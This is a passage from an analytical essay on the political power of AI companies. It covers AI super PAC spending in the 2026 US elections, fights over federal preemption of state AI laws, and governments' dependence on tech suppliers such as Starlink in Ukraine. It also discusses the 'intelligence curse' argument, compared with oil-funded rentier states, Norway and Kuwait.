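Its Democratic arm spent $8.16 million against Bores, according to Transformer's *Think Big* (2026). Public First's Democratic arm spent $15.03 million to support him, nearly twice as much. Bores narrowly lost in June to another state legislator, Micah Lasher.

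Bores lost even though his side spent more, so the bigger spender doesn't always win primaries. Attacks may work better than praise, or he may have started too far behind for either side's money to matter, but one race isn't enough to tell which. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) describes the race as neither a simple victory for super PAC money nor a sign that candidates will now avoid AI safety.

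Leading the Future also lost support from two donors over the win. Brockman backed out of giving it another $25 million after OpenAI employees protested. Ron Conway, its only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from the group in October and said he would not give again.

### Influence through fear and access

A campaign against one politician can influence others even if it sways no voters, as long as those politicians believe it did. If the $8 million spent against Bores had persuaded 100 legislators not to regulate AI, the cost would have been $80,000 each. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for regulation, accuses Leading the Future of trying to intimidate lawmakers in this way. Its candidates' win rate would not show whether the intimidation worked.

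The cryptocurrency industry had already tried this approach. In 2024 its super PAC, Fairshake, spent about $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who lost. In 2025 Congress passed a law on digital currencies that the industry wanted. But in 2026 Brown returned to the Senate, partly by campaigning on voters' unease about data centres.

So far there is little sign that fear has silenced politicians on AI. Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, who wrote major state AI laws, won seats in Congress in November with Public First's support. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new caucus on AI safety and innovation. Politicians are easier to frighten on a subject that few voters care about, but in an exit poll two thirds of voters said AI would do society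 more harm than good. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear those voters much more than they fear the industry's money.

Donors can also hope for gratitude from the candidates they help elect. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the ads often did not mention AI. Money from Leading the Future paid for an ad praising Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, for fighting Trump's movement, and for another calling a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Public First's groups also ran ads for and against Trump, depending on the audience. Voters who respond to such ads have not endorsed any AI policy, but the winning candidates know who paid for the ads.

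However, politicians do not reliably support the policies of groups that spend money to elect them. McAdams, one of the candidates who benefited most from Leading the Future's spending, has called for federal guardrails on AI. Byron Donalds, the new governor of Florida, supported state AI rules after the network had spent over $2 million on ads for him.

Musk got much more after spending more than $290 million on the 2024 election, most of it on Trump's campaign. *Elon Musk spent more than $290 million on the 2024 election* (Wright and Leeds-Matthews, 2025) describes his access to the new administration as unprecedented. He led its programme of spending cuts and was soon reshaping federal agencies. But in the summer of 2025 Congress passed Trump's main budget bill, which ended the tax credit for buyers of electric cars, even though Musk had publicly attacked it.

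### The fight over state AI laws

An earlier version of that budget bill would also have discouraged states from regulating AI, by denying those that regulated AI companies heavily a share of $500 million for AI development. The Senate removed this provision by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025). The margin overstates the opposition, because even Ted Cruz, who had promoted the provision, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed.

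Eight months earlier, according to the Brennan Center, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had given the legal maximum of $3,300 each to Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn. Blackburn later helped lead the move to strike the provision, so Altman had given the same amount to leaders on both sides.

Republican leaders next tried to attach a ban to the annual defence bill, but gave up in December 2025. That month, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to sue states with "burdensome" AI laws. But only Congress can override state laws, as Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump's national AI standard* (2026) points out. In March, the White House and its allies in Congress tried a third time, through a package of bills on children's online safety, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*. Large technology companies were increasingly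 lobbying for a single national rule, but by December 2026 Congress had not passed one.

Supporters of a national rule have serious arguments. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a December debate in which the industry representative Matt Schruers said that conflicting state laws can make compliance difficult. For example, some require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do so. He argued that small businesses suffer most. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, replied that states had acted because Congress had not, and that a three-year freeze on state laws would be "a lifetime in AI".

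The three-year freeze comes from a draft bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published in June. It would have let states regulate how people use AI, but not how companies build it. In return, large AI developers would have had to publish safety plans and hire independent auditors every six months, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

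Trahan is now rewriting the pair's current bill, the FRONTIER Act, in the states' favour, so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They will need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require, and they cannot override a presidential veto on their own. So either party can probably stop the other from passing a law. Deadlock usually helps companies that want to avoid regulation, but here it leaves the states free to regulate. Democrats also won full control of six more state governments in November.

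Over about a year and a half, the president and large technology companies failed to get an override through a Congress that the president's party controlled. A dominant actor would not lose like that on something it badly wanted. But passing any law is hard, so a better test would be whether Congress can impose a costly rule that the whole industry opposes, which it has not yet done.

Colorado is better evidence of the industry's strength. The state passed a broad AI law in 2024. Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the law with a weaker one that relies on notices to the public. The new version removes many important safety and testing requirements, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can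 Erase State AI* (2026). On the four-stage test, Colorado adopted the original law but never carried it out. But the case does not show that a company could have done this alone, because the federal government also opposed the law and Governor Jared Polis had doubts about it when he signed it.

### Would AI donors stay divided?

Bores had $15 million of outside support partly because rich people in the AI industry disagree about regulation. People within the same company also disagree. OpenAI employees objected to their president's donations, and staff at Google DeepMind and Meta have given money to Public First's committees.

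The disagreement is partly about principle and may also be partly commercial. Citation Needed reports that critics suspect Anthropic of promoting rules that would help its business. Large companies can afford auditors more easily than small ones, so strict rules can protect them from new competitors. The June draft does not fit that suspicion well, because its auditing rules applied only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which would have covered Anthropic but exempted start-ups.

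Both networks promote AI, so they would probably unite against a special tax on AI profits, as Alder and Birch would. A candidate like Bores would then have little of the industry's money behind him.

If one company became dominant, commercial rivalry would matter much less. Suppose Alder bought Birch, which had been funding the campaigns of politicians who wanted to regulate Alder. The merged company would have little reason to keep funding them. Its founders might still sincerely want safety rules and even ask parliament for them. But a company that supports an audit requirement may still fight a law to break it up, so its support for some rules would not show that parliament could impose others.

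Opposition could still come from other industries, trade unions and angry voters, who did more than Public First to defeat the industry's allies in 2026. It could also come from the company's own employees. OpenAI's employees could pressure Brockman because OpenAI needed them, but a company that had automated its research would need its employees much less.

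## Could a government become too dependent on AI companies to decide against them?

A company that never donates to a campaign can still defeat a law if officials fear what would happen without the company. They may fear for the economy, which gives the company structural power. They may also fear for the government's own work, like the minister who left Alder alone because its software paid out the pensions. This second fear comes from *operational dependence*, a government's inability to do its own work without a particular supplier.

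### Why officials avoid scaring investors

In 1977 the American political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that business has a privileged position among interest groups. Company owners decide how much to invest and how many people to employ, and in Lindblom's view no government can be indifferent to those decisions, as Blokland explains in *Politics is no Match for Business*. A government can forbid a factory to pollute, but in a market economy it can't order anyone to build a factory that would lose money, so it has to make the investment attractive.

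Lindblom took the argument further in "The Market as Prison" (1982), arguing that many reforms are automatically punished by unemployment or slow growth. Farrelly (2007), in *Lindblom on The Market As Prison*, gives the example of doubling the minimum wage overnight. Business owners would cut jobs and move capital abroad, so no party proposes it. Each owner reacts to lower expected profits, and politicians learn to expect this, so owners don't need to lobby or even agree with one another.

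Taken literally, this would rule out much that democracies have done, such as paid holidays and clean-air laws. On Farrelly's milder reading, the market represses change without stopping it completely. The punishment may also be a real harm. If doubling the minimum wage would put people out of work, a party that refuses to do it may be protecting workers as much as owners.

In Lindblom's account, though, many owners react separately, and the size of their reaction roughly reflects what the reform costs them. A dominant company could choose to react more strongly. Suppose a tax would make one of three planned data centres unprofitable. If three companies were building one each, one would cancel. Alder, building all three, could cancel them all and start again once parliament repealed the tax. Amalgamated's shutdown in Montana worked in much this way. But Alder would give up the profits from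 the other two data centres while it waited, so parliament might reasonably suspect that a threat to cancel all three was a bluff.

### What changes when the public is watching

In *Quiet politics and business power*, Culpepper (2011) studied the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. A hostile takeover, the purchase of a company against its managers' wishes, can cost many people their jobs, but voters rarely follow the subject. Parties and legislatures mostly left the rules to organised managers. Culpepper called this quiet politics, and argued that business loses influence as the public starts to care. A ban on the merger of Alder and Birch is also a rule about who may buy whom, so it could easily get little public attention too.

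The political scientist Mark A. Smith examined well over two thousand issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce, a leading business lobby, had taken a position. According to American Affairs, the Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side. In Chile, student protests put tax reform on the agenda by breaking what Duck of Minerva's *Structural Power in Latin America* describes as an implicit business veto over taxes. A reform followed in 2014, but no mass movement campaigned for the bill while Congress worked on it, and business won important concessions.

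Public attention doesn't always hurt business either. Swiss voters backed limits on executive pay despite united business opposition, but they rejected an inheritance tax after business associations said it would kill small and medium-sized companies (Culpepper 2021, *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*). Heinrich's *Beyond formal politics* uses "epistemic business power" for companies' ability to shape what officials, experts and the public believe, including which issues they notice.

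AI was hotly debated in the 2026 elections, which should make it harder for the industry to prevail on the questions voters ask about. But voters can follow only a few issues at once. If they are focused on whether AI is dangerous, the people negotiating a ministry's software contract may set its terms with little public scrutiny.

### How much of the economy rests on AI?

David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser until March 2026, wrote in May that stopping progress in AI would be "equivalent to halting the U.S. economy". He added that AI had supplied 75 per cent of growth in the first quarter (Fortune, 2026).

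Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, uses the US Federal Reserve's main economic model and gets a much smaller figure. Spending on data centres and their equipment has reached about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 per cent of GDP, which is about 1.3 percentage points above the earlier trend. But Furman assumes that three quarters of the extra spending goes on imports, which add nothing to American GDP, leaving roughly 0.3 per cent. The boom in share prices adds about as much again. Together, the spending and the share prices have raised GDP by about 0.6 per cent and lowered unemployment by 0.3 percentage points. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) likewise found that AI investment in 2025 gave demand a very large boost but added less to growth.

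If construction stopped and the gains in AI shares vanished, growth in Furman's model would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter of a point lower in the year after, which is "nothing resembling a recession". Furman stresses that this is only one model. It also treats a bust as a boom in reverse, but a bust can do extra damage when companies have borrowed heavily.

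The Bank of England's November 2026 report put this year's borrowing by the largest data-centre builders at more than $305 billion, according to Milliken and Seers, in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. The AI sector was issuing more debt than most governments, including Britain's. The Bank called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one place more likely to spread. In July it had estimated that a sharp fall in AI shares could take up to 2.2 percentage points off British GDP, according to LBC's *Rapid AI advances increasing financial stability risks, Bank of England warns* (2026). That is far more than Furman's figure for the United States, but the Bank was examining a deliberately bad case.

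Government borrowing is also exposed to investors' expectations that AI will make economies more productive. The Bank of England warned in September that a change in those expectations could affect government debt as well as AI shares, according to The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns*. A finance minister considering a strict AI law might therefore worry about the interest on the national debt, even in a country with no large AI company.

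If Furman's numbers are right, the US economy could withstand a decision against AI companies that slowed the industry. But officials act on what they believe, and one who agreed with Sacks would expect the slowdown to be economically ruinous.

### Have officials actually held back?

Some evidence suggests that officials link regulation with investment. While still in office, Sacks said that a reversal in AI investment would risk a recession and that "we can't afford to go backwards", according to Asianet Newsable. In February 2026, Pierre Yared, then the acting head of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, said that the administration did not want to prevent the build-out with "government overregulation" (Niquette and Shirley, 2026, *White House economist dismisses Citrini AI risk report as 'science fiction'*).

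But the administration had other reasons. Trump scrapped President Biden's safety requirements for AI developers soon after taking office in January 2025, when the boom was much smaller. He usually cites competition with China, saying "whoever wins AI wins". In September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI development to slow down, Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett told CNN that he did not expect market turmoil. Hassett also endorsed Amodei's proposal to place independent observers inside AI companies, modeled on bank supervisors, according to Anews' *White House economic adviser downplays market risks from AI safety warnings* (2026). His remarks do not sound like those of an official terrified of the stock market, but endorsing observers is easy, and AI shares had swung wildly that summer on fears of a slowdown.

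None of these statements shows an official giving up a particular rule to save investment, though structural power may leave no such record, as in Gary. At most, the American evidence shows that fear for the economy strengthened a policy the White House already wanted.

Ireland, a clearer example, built its economy around American technology companies, and Irish governments of different parties have all had to consider those companies' demands. Culpepper describes work by Dorothee Bohle and Aidan Regan which found that tax policies favouring the companies survived a financial crisis and years of austerity. Yet the companies also came to rely on Ireland to defend them in the European Union, and many Irish voters presumably liked the jobs. Hungary courted German carmakers in a similar way while imposing punishing taxes on foreign banks. So even a government that badly needs foreign investment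 can choose which investors to offend. It would have less choice if one company supplied most of the investment.

### How a supplier becomes hard to replace

Suppose the pensions agency came to depend on Alder without planning to. It first bought a tool that summarised letters from pensioners. The tool worked, so the agency connected it to the payment records, and later let it calculate awards and flag fraud. Each step saved money but gave the agency's engineers more to rebuild if they changed supplier.

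Meanwhile, the staff who had calculated awards by hand retired, and the agency did not replace them. After a few years, nobody there could do the work without the software or properly check a rival supplier's offer.

Switching suppliers is also expensive. Suppose a rival would do the job for $80 million a year, but moving to it would cost $150 million. Spread over a five-year contract, the move adds $30 million a year, so the agency saves money by staying with Alder at any price below $110 million a year. A government can usually find the money if it must, but shortening the time a switch takes is harder. If Alder can end the contract at three months' notice and a replacement takes two years to install, the country faces 21 months in which it can't reliably pay pensions.

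Finally, Alder keeps control of the product after selling it. Most advanced AI runs on the developer's computers or on a cloud company's, and the developer can update a model, retire it or change what customers may use it for. An update may alter decisions that the agency has already tested. Secrecy about how a system works also makes it hard to check. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) cites OpenAI's refusal to publish GPT-4's size, training data or training method as an obstacle to oversight. The terms of use matter most to armies, and were central to the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War.

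### Starlink in Ukraine

The best-documented case of a government depending on one private supplier is Ukraine's use of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. When Russia invaded in February 2022, a Russian cyberattack knocked out thousands of modems on a satellite network that Ukraine's forces used. Two days later Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, publicly asked Elon Musk for Starlink, and Musk switched it on within hours. Ukrainian troops were soon using it to direct artillery and drones, and no other network could offer anything comparable. Poland and other donors paid for many of the terminals, and in 2023 the Pentagon took on a contract for the service.

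In February 2023, SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said publicly that the company had never intended Starlink to be used as a weapon and had taken steps to restrict Ukraine's use of it to control drones.

No one disputes that Musk refused to support a Ukrainian attack on the Russian fleet in Crimea in 2022. Walter Isaacson first wrote in his 2023 biography of Musk that Musk had ordered engineers to turn off Starlink coverage near the coast, and that Ukraine's explosive drone boats then lost their connection. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on, and that he had turned down an urgent request to activate it because SpaceX would have been complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson accepted the correction. Musk later added that American sanctions barred SpaceX from serving Crimea without government approval, and that he would have obeyed an order from the US president.

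Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had ordered Starlink shut down over parts of southern Ukraine during a counteroffensive in autumn 2022, and that Ukrainian troops lost contact and failed to surround a Russian position. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. Reuters had earlier reported that in early 2025 American negotiators raised the possibility of cutting off Ukraine's access to Starlink while pressing for a minerals deal. Musk denied this. If the earlier report is right, the US government used a private company's service to threaten Ukraine.

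Even on the undisputed facts about Crimea, a businessman abroad was able to stop a lawful military operation that Ukraine's government had decided to carry out. Ukraine could not order SpaceX to do anything, because the company answers to American law.

But Musk's power covered only where and how Ukraine could use one service. Ukraine kept fighting a war that he had publicly urged it to settle, and its government could still criticize him. Mykhailo Podolyak, an adviser to Ukraine's president, publicly blamed Musk's refusal for civilian deaths from missiles that the Russian fleet later fired. Depending on Starlink was also dangerous when nobody meant any harm. In July 2025, a software failure took it down for about two and a half hours, including along the front.

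### Which governments rely on which AI companies?

The US government has spread its purchases among several AI companies. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to four developers: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Over the following weeks OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offered their systems to federal agencies for a dollar or less. Such low prices save taxpayers money, but they can also help a company get its product built into an agency's work before the full price applies.

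Britain signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025. Its health service had already given a group led by Palantir, an American data-analysis company, a contract worth up to £330 million to connect hospital data in England. But contract values are a poor guide to dependence, because a small contract for software that pays pensions could make a government more dependent than a large one for software that drafts emails. Governments also rarely publish how long an agency could manage without its supplier.

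Governments outside the United States have an additional worry, because American suppliers must obey the US government. Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026) points out that the European Union leads the world in regulating digital markets but depends heavily on outside providers for the computing and models behind AI. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after Trump imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court. The court decided that year to move to open-source office software from Germany.

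A supplier can also act on its own initiative. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud storage and AI services to an Israeli military intelligence unit, after *The Guardian* reported that the unit was using them for mass surveillance of Palestinians. Many people thought Microsoft was right, but a company was still deciding what work a state's army could do with its products. The effect was apparently limited, because the unit had reportedly moved its data beforehand.

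### Could a government switch, or hit back?

The Israeli unit could leave because other companies sell similar services. Furman makes the same point about AI models in *A conversation with Jared Bernstein and Jason Furman* (Krugman, 2026), noting that Claude will even suggest ChatGPT to a user who complains about the bill, and prepare a file to take along. A person can switch in minutes, but a ministry has to reconnect its databases, repeat its security checks and retrain its staff. AI that writes software should make some of that work faster. Rival companies also help less when the government's dispute is with the whole industry, or when they all rent computers from the same cloud company. After recent failures at Microsoft and Google, the Bank of England warned banks against relying on a single provider of critical software, and the same advice would suit a pensions agency.

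Open-weight models offer more protection because a government can run them on its own machines and no supplier can withdraw them. The six-month lag that Goldstein and Salib estimate hardly matters for calculating pensions, but an army or a cyber-defence agency may not accept it. The government would also need to have its own chips and engineers before a dispute starts.

The supplier also depends on the state. Culpepper's *Structural Power and Contemporary Politics* (2016) describes structural power as mutual dependence, because companies earn their income in markets that states regulate. Cohen's *Oligarchy, State, and Cryptopia* argues that even technology billionaires who call for less government rely on a strong and wealthy state for their fortunes.

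Government contracts are the weakest form of this leverage. If the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million on Anthropic in one year, it would have supplied about 0.3 per cent of the company's current annualised revenue. Electricity and permits matter much more. Singh and Reuel note that a state could threaten to cut companies off from a public grid, and they cite a forecast that data centres worldwide will use about 945 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, more than double their recent consumption. Permits can slow even a company that the government is eager to please. Brandenburg's leaders were delighted when Tesla chose their state for a car factory. Tesla planned to start production there in July 2021, but environmental checks and residents' objections held up the final permit, and the factory opened only in March 2022.

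How much this leverage helps the government depends on whether it can hold out longer than Alder. Refusing a permit would delay Alder's next data centre by months or years, but pensioners would notice a missed payment within weeks. Cutting off a data centre's power would hurt Alder at once, but it would also stop pension payments if the pensions software runs there.

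## Would voters lose influence if the state no longer needed their work and taxes?

Governments also depend on ordinary people's work to fund the state, so they have a selfish reason to keep workers healthy, educated and reasonably content. Some researchers fear that AI could remove this reason while elections continue as before.

The argument is that if AI took over most paid work, tax revenue would come mainly from a few AI companies instead of from wages. People without jobs could not pressure the government by striking. The government would gain nothing for itself by serving most of its citizens, and their only remaining power over it would be the vote.

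### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 online essay series, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that states and companies care about ordinary people for two reasons. People make them money, through taxes or profits, and can affect who holds power, by voting or threatening to revolt. Technology companies give programmers free meals and do their laundry because losing them would cost more. States build schools for much the same reason.

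Suppose a training course costs the government $10,000 and raises a worker's lifetime earnings by $40,000. If the government collects 30 per cent of the increase as tax, it gets back $12,000, so even a finance minister who cared nothing for the worker would pay for the course. If AI does most of the work and the course adds only $4,000 to her earnings, the government gets back $1,200 and loses money on the course, though voters may still want it.

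Drago and Laine compare AI to oil, which also takes a lot of capital to exploit and gives a few owners an income that hardly depends on other people's work. A *rentier state* lives mainly on income from a resource rather than on taxing its people's work. Many such states have neglected their citizens, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect the AI version to be stronger, because oil runs out and still takes some people to extract. They say the AI curse is taking hold when the revenue of rich countries starts to look like that of oil states. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia.

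Drago and Laine accept that cultures and institutions can resist incentives for a long time, but think they usually give way in the end. One of their examples is the change from bronze to iron. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite in chariots could fight with it, and that elite ruled. Power spread more widely once there was enough iron to arm large numbers of ordinary men. Changes like this took centuries, however, so we can infer little from them about what a parliament could do in its next few terms.

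### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and colleagues start from a similar observation in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) but reach a more extreme conclusion. According to 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, they argue that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on human labour and thinking. AI could weaken this tie even if it always followed instructions, because organisations that hand work to AI would outcompete those that don't. Eventually, a company's share price might collapse because its board overruled an AI that had a better strategy. Officials might no longer understand the systems running a public service well enough to change them.

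The two accounts differ over who loses. In Drago and Laine's account, the owners of AI and the people running the state do well and stop needing everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues think even those people could eventually lose control, without anybody planning it. They also give culture a larger role, since a flood of AI-made films, news and conversation could change what people want.

Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that the state's incentives could lead to concentrated power but doubts that everyone would lose control. If AI earns no wages, all income goes to the people who own capital. The leaders of a few countries and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and they are few enough to agree on a way to stop it. Davidson guesses that, if AI does what its developers intend, the disempowerment of all humans is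 about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration. Concentrated power is enough to threaten voters, because Alder could dominate parliament for decades before its founders lost control of Alder.

### What oil did to governments

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, found that among 113 states between 1971 and 1997, those that relied more on oil exports tended to be more authoritarian, and not only in the Middle East. Exports of other minerals had a similar association with authoritarian rule, but exports of other commodities did not. This fits fairly well with the idea that voters lose influence when the state doesn't need their work, because an oil well needs far fewer workers than a coffee harvest.

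Ross tested three explanations and found at least limited support for each. The first is that oil lets a government keep taxes low and hand out favours, which dampens demands for democracy. The second is that oil pays for security forces. The third is that oil can make a country rich without the social changes that usually support democracy. Only the first resembles Drago and Laine's argument, but in it the government buys off its citizens instead of neglecting them.

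Comparing countries with one another can wrongly suggest that oil causes autocracy. Suppose one country was a monarchy before it found oil and still is, while a neighbour without oil has always been a democracy. Comparing the two links oil to autocracy, but the first country's own history shows no such link, because the monarchy came before the oil. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo argued that lasting differences of this kind had biased earlier studies. They collected data going back to 1800 and looked at what happened within each country as its dependence on resources changed. In their 2008 draft, they reported that dependence on oil and minerals is not associated with the undermining of democracy or with less complete transitions to it.

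Their design can miss cases where oil prevented democracy. If the kingdom would have become a democracy without oil, its record still shows no change, so researchers have to judge what would have happened otherwise. The effect of oil may also have changed over time. Andersen and Ross replied that oil began to obstruct democracy only after the 1970s, when governments took over income that foreign oil companies had been keeping. A study that starts in 1800 therefore includes many decades before oil made states rich.

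With AI, a country becomes something like a rentier state only if it manages to tax AI profits. If those profits go to foreign shareholders instead, the country loses its wage taxes and gets little in return, so its government is poor as well as indifferent to voters.

Even researchers on Ross's side of the debate mostly claim that oil helps dictatorships survive, not that it destroys democracies. The argument that AI would weaken voters' influence depends on something closer to the second claim.

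### Why Norway kept its democracy

Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. A plausible reason is that an autocrat can use the oil money to pay soldiers and supporters before anyone else has a say in it, while in an established democracy, parties compete for control of the money and courts, auditors and journalists already monitor it.

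Nineteenth-century Peru shows what can happen where the state is weak. The government sold guano, a fertiliser made of bird droppings, and used the income to abolish a tax on its people in 1855 and to borrow heavily. The sociologist Miguel Centeno, whom Drago and Laine quote in a reply to readers, writes that guano let the Peruvian state exist without "the remotest contact" with the society it ruled.

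Norway put its oil money into a public fund, which held more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person, when Drago and Laine wrote. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden warns against assuming that other countries could do the same. When Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with little corruption and a well-functioning bureaucracy. Drago and Laine conclude that few countries could follow Norway's example. But the leading AI companies might become dominant in some of the world's oldest democracies, and Norway may be a better guide to those countries than Congo or Saudi Arabia.

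One reader objected that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways for the comparison to show that institutions made the difference. Norway is also a mild test of the argument, because about 70 per cent of its state revenue comes from sources other than oil and most Norwegian adults have jobs. They could still strike, and the government still needs their taxes. Nobody has seen an established democracy in which four fifths of the revenue comes from a windfall and most adults have no work.

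Chile around 1900 came closer to not needing its voters' taxes. Nitrate and iodine made up only 14 per cent of its economy but supplied half of the government's income, and Centeno argues that this money let the state expand without confronting the country's extreme inequality. Congress continued to meet throughout this period. Landlords also controlled many rural votes at the time, so nitrate money was not the only reason the poor had little influence.

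### Have jobs and tax revenue begun to shift?

So far, AI has hurt some workers without making workers in general dispensable. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, cite a 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues that found employment among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 16 per cent relative to other workers, with no such fall among experienced workers in the same occupations. Irwin and colleagues say it is still unclear whether AI will cause mass unemployment. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* finds that current models disagree widely about which occupations are vulnerable. Furman's estimates suggest that the AI boom is currently lowering US unemployment slightly.

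The tax base has hardly moved towards AI developers either. Anthropic is still making operating losses, and a company without profits pays little corporate tax. Chip makers such as Nvidia make very large profits, but taxes on people's incomes and wages still bring in about four fifths of federal revenue.

If automation did go much further, labour taxes could not support a modern state. Irwin and colleagues reproduce a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that such taxes can raise, as a share of GDP:

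(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital, and ε measures how much taxable work shrinks when taxes on it rise. In the table, ε is 0.5.

| Capital's share of income | Most that labour taxes can raise | Tax rate on wages needed |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 46% of GDP | 77% |
| 80% | 18% of GDP | 91% |
| 95% | 5% of GDP | 98% |

In the second row, the government would have to take nearly all wages in tax to raise as much as the US federal government now collects from all sources. Long before wage taxes rose that high, it would have to turn to taxes on capital, consumption or AI itself, because workers could no longer supply most of the revenue it needed.

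### Are a few large taxpayers easy to tax?

Alder and Birch together pay a fifth of their country's taxes. Tax inspectors may prefer two large companies to ten million households, because there are fewer accounts to check and a data centre is hard to hide. Norway taxes oil profits at 78 per cent, and oil companies stay because the oil is there.

AI profits can move more easily than oil. Irwin and colleagues point out that multinational companies avoid tax by transferring software and other intangible property to subsidiaries in low-tax countries. Suppose Alder makes a $10 billion profit at home, where the tax rate is 25 per cent, and owes $2.5 billion. If a foreign subsidiary owns the rights to Alder's AI model and charges Alder $9 billion a year to use it, only $1 billion of profit remains at home, and the tax there falls to $250 million, even if none of Alder's chips move.

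A large taxpayer can also bargain in a way that a single worker cannot. One nurse emigrating has almost no effect on tax revenue, but if Alder shifts its profits abroad in the year of the merger vote, the government must borrow, raise other taxes or cut spending almost at once. Drago and Laine add that countries compete, so one that taxed AI heavily to give everybody an income might fall behind those that did not.

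This makes the comparison with oil states incomplete. An oil state usually owns the oil or controls access to it, so the money makes its rulers independent of almost everyone at home. Drago and Laine describe AI companies as the new rentiers. If they are right, a government might come to need Alder's taxes instead of its citizens'. It would then have fiscal reasons to please Alder as well as operational ones, such as keeping the pensions software running.

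The outcome depends on how well the government and Alder could each do without the other. A small country that hosts Alder's headquarters but buys few of its products has little leverage if Alder threatens to leave. A large country can tax Alder's sales to its residents, even if the company books its profits elsewhere. Having several AI companies also helps, because the government then loses a smaller share of its revenue if one of them moves its profits abroad.

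Automation may weaken some workers' strikes more than others. If a port replaces a thousand dockers with machines maintained by twenty technicians, those twenty can still close the port. They might use that power to defend their own pay, though, and an employer can afford to pay twenty people extremely well. Unemployed people would need the technicians to strike on their behalf.

### Pensioners vote, and governments pay them

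Pensioners are a serious problem for the argument. Most no longer work, yet democracies spend very large sums on them. If a government served only the people whose work it needed, pensions would be one of the first things it cut.

Older people are more likely to vote than any other age group, according to The Political Quarterly. Many live on pensions, savings and property, so they have reason to worry more about inflation and less about unemployment than workers do. Vlandas's *Grey power, pension reforms and the politics of slow growth in Europe* finds that pensioners punish governments more harshly for inflation than other voters do, and less harshly for unemployment than low-skilled workers do. Some people fear that ageing countries will run their economies for the old at everyone else's expense. Another article in The Political Quarterly calls the British evidence for this mixed, and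 argues that pensioners' relative prosperity is a political achievement, because welfare states do not exist only to make economies efficient.

But pensioners may owe some of their success to people who work. Workers have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves, so many of them support pensions too. Pensioners can also say that they paid in for forty years, a claim that people who had never found a job could not make. And workers help protect the elections in which pensioners do well, because a government that cancelled a vote would risk strikes by people it needs.

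On the other hand, pensioners keep winning money from workers, whom the state needs much more. If economic importance determined political influence, workers should be able to refuse to pay for pensions. A jobless majority would also have far more votes than pensioners have now.

But it would face different opponents. Suppose support for people who do not work costs $1 trillion a year. If 100 million workers pay for it, each pays $10,000, and few will campaign for a cut. If five AI companies pay for it, each pays $200 billion and has a strong reason to fight. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, this is when a small group spends most on politics. Pensioners' success shows that votes can win money from many small taxpayers, but that is probably much easier than winning it from five very large companies.

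Kuwait is a rare case of voters whose taxes the state does not need. Oil provides most of the government's revenue, Kuwaitis pay no income tax, and most citizens with jobs work for the state. Kuwait was never a full democracy, since the emir chose the prime minister, but for decades its citizens elected a parliament that pressed for higher pay and debt relief, and sometimes got it. Voters therefore had some influence over state spending, but they could not stop the emir from suspending parliament in May 2024 for up to four years.

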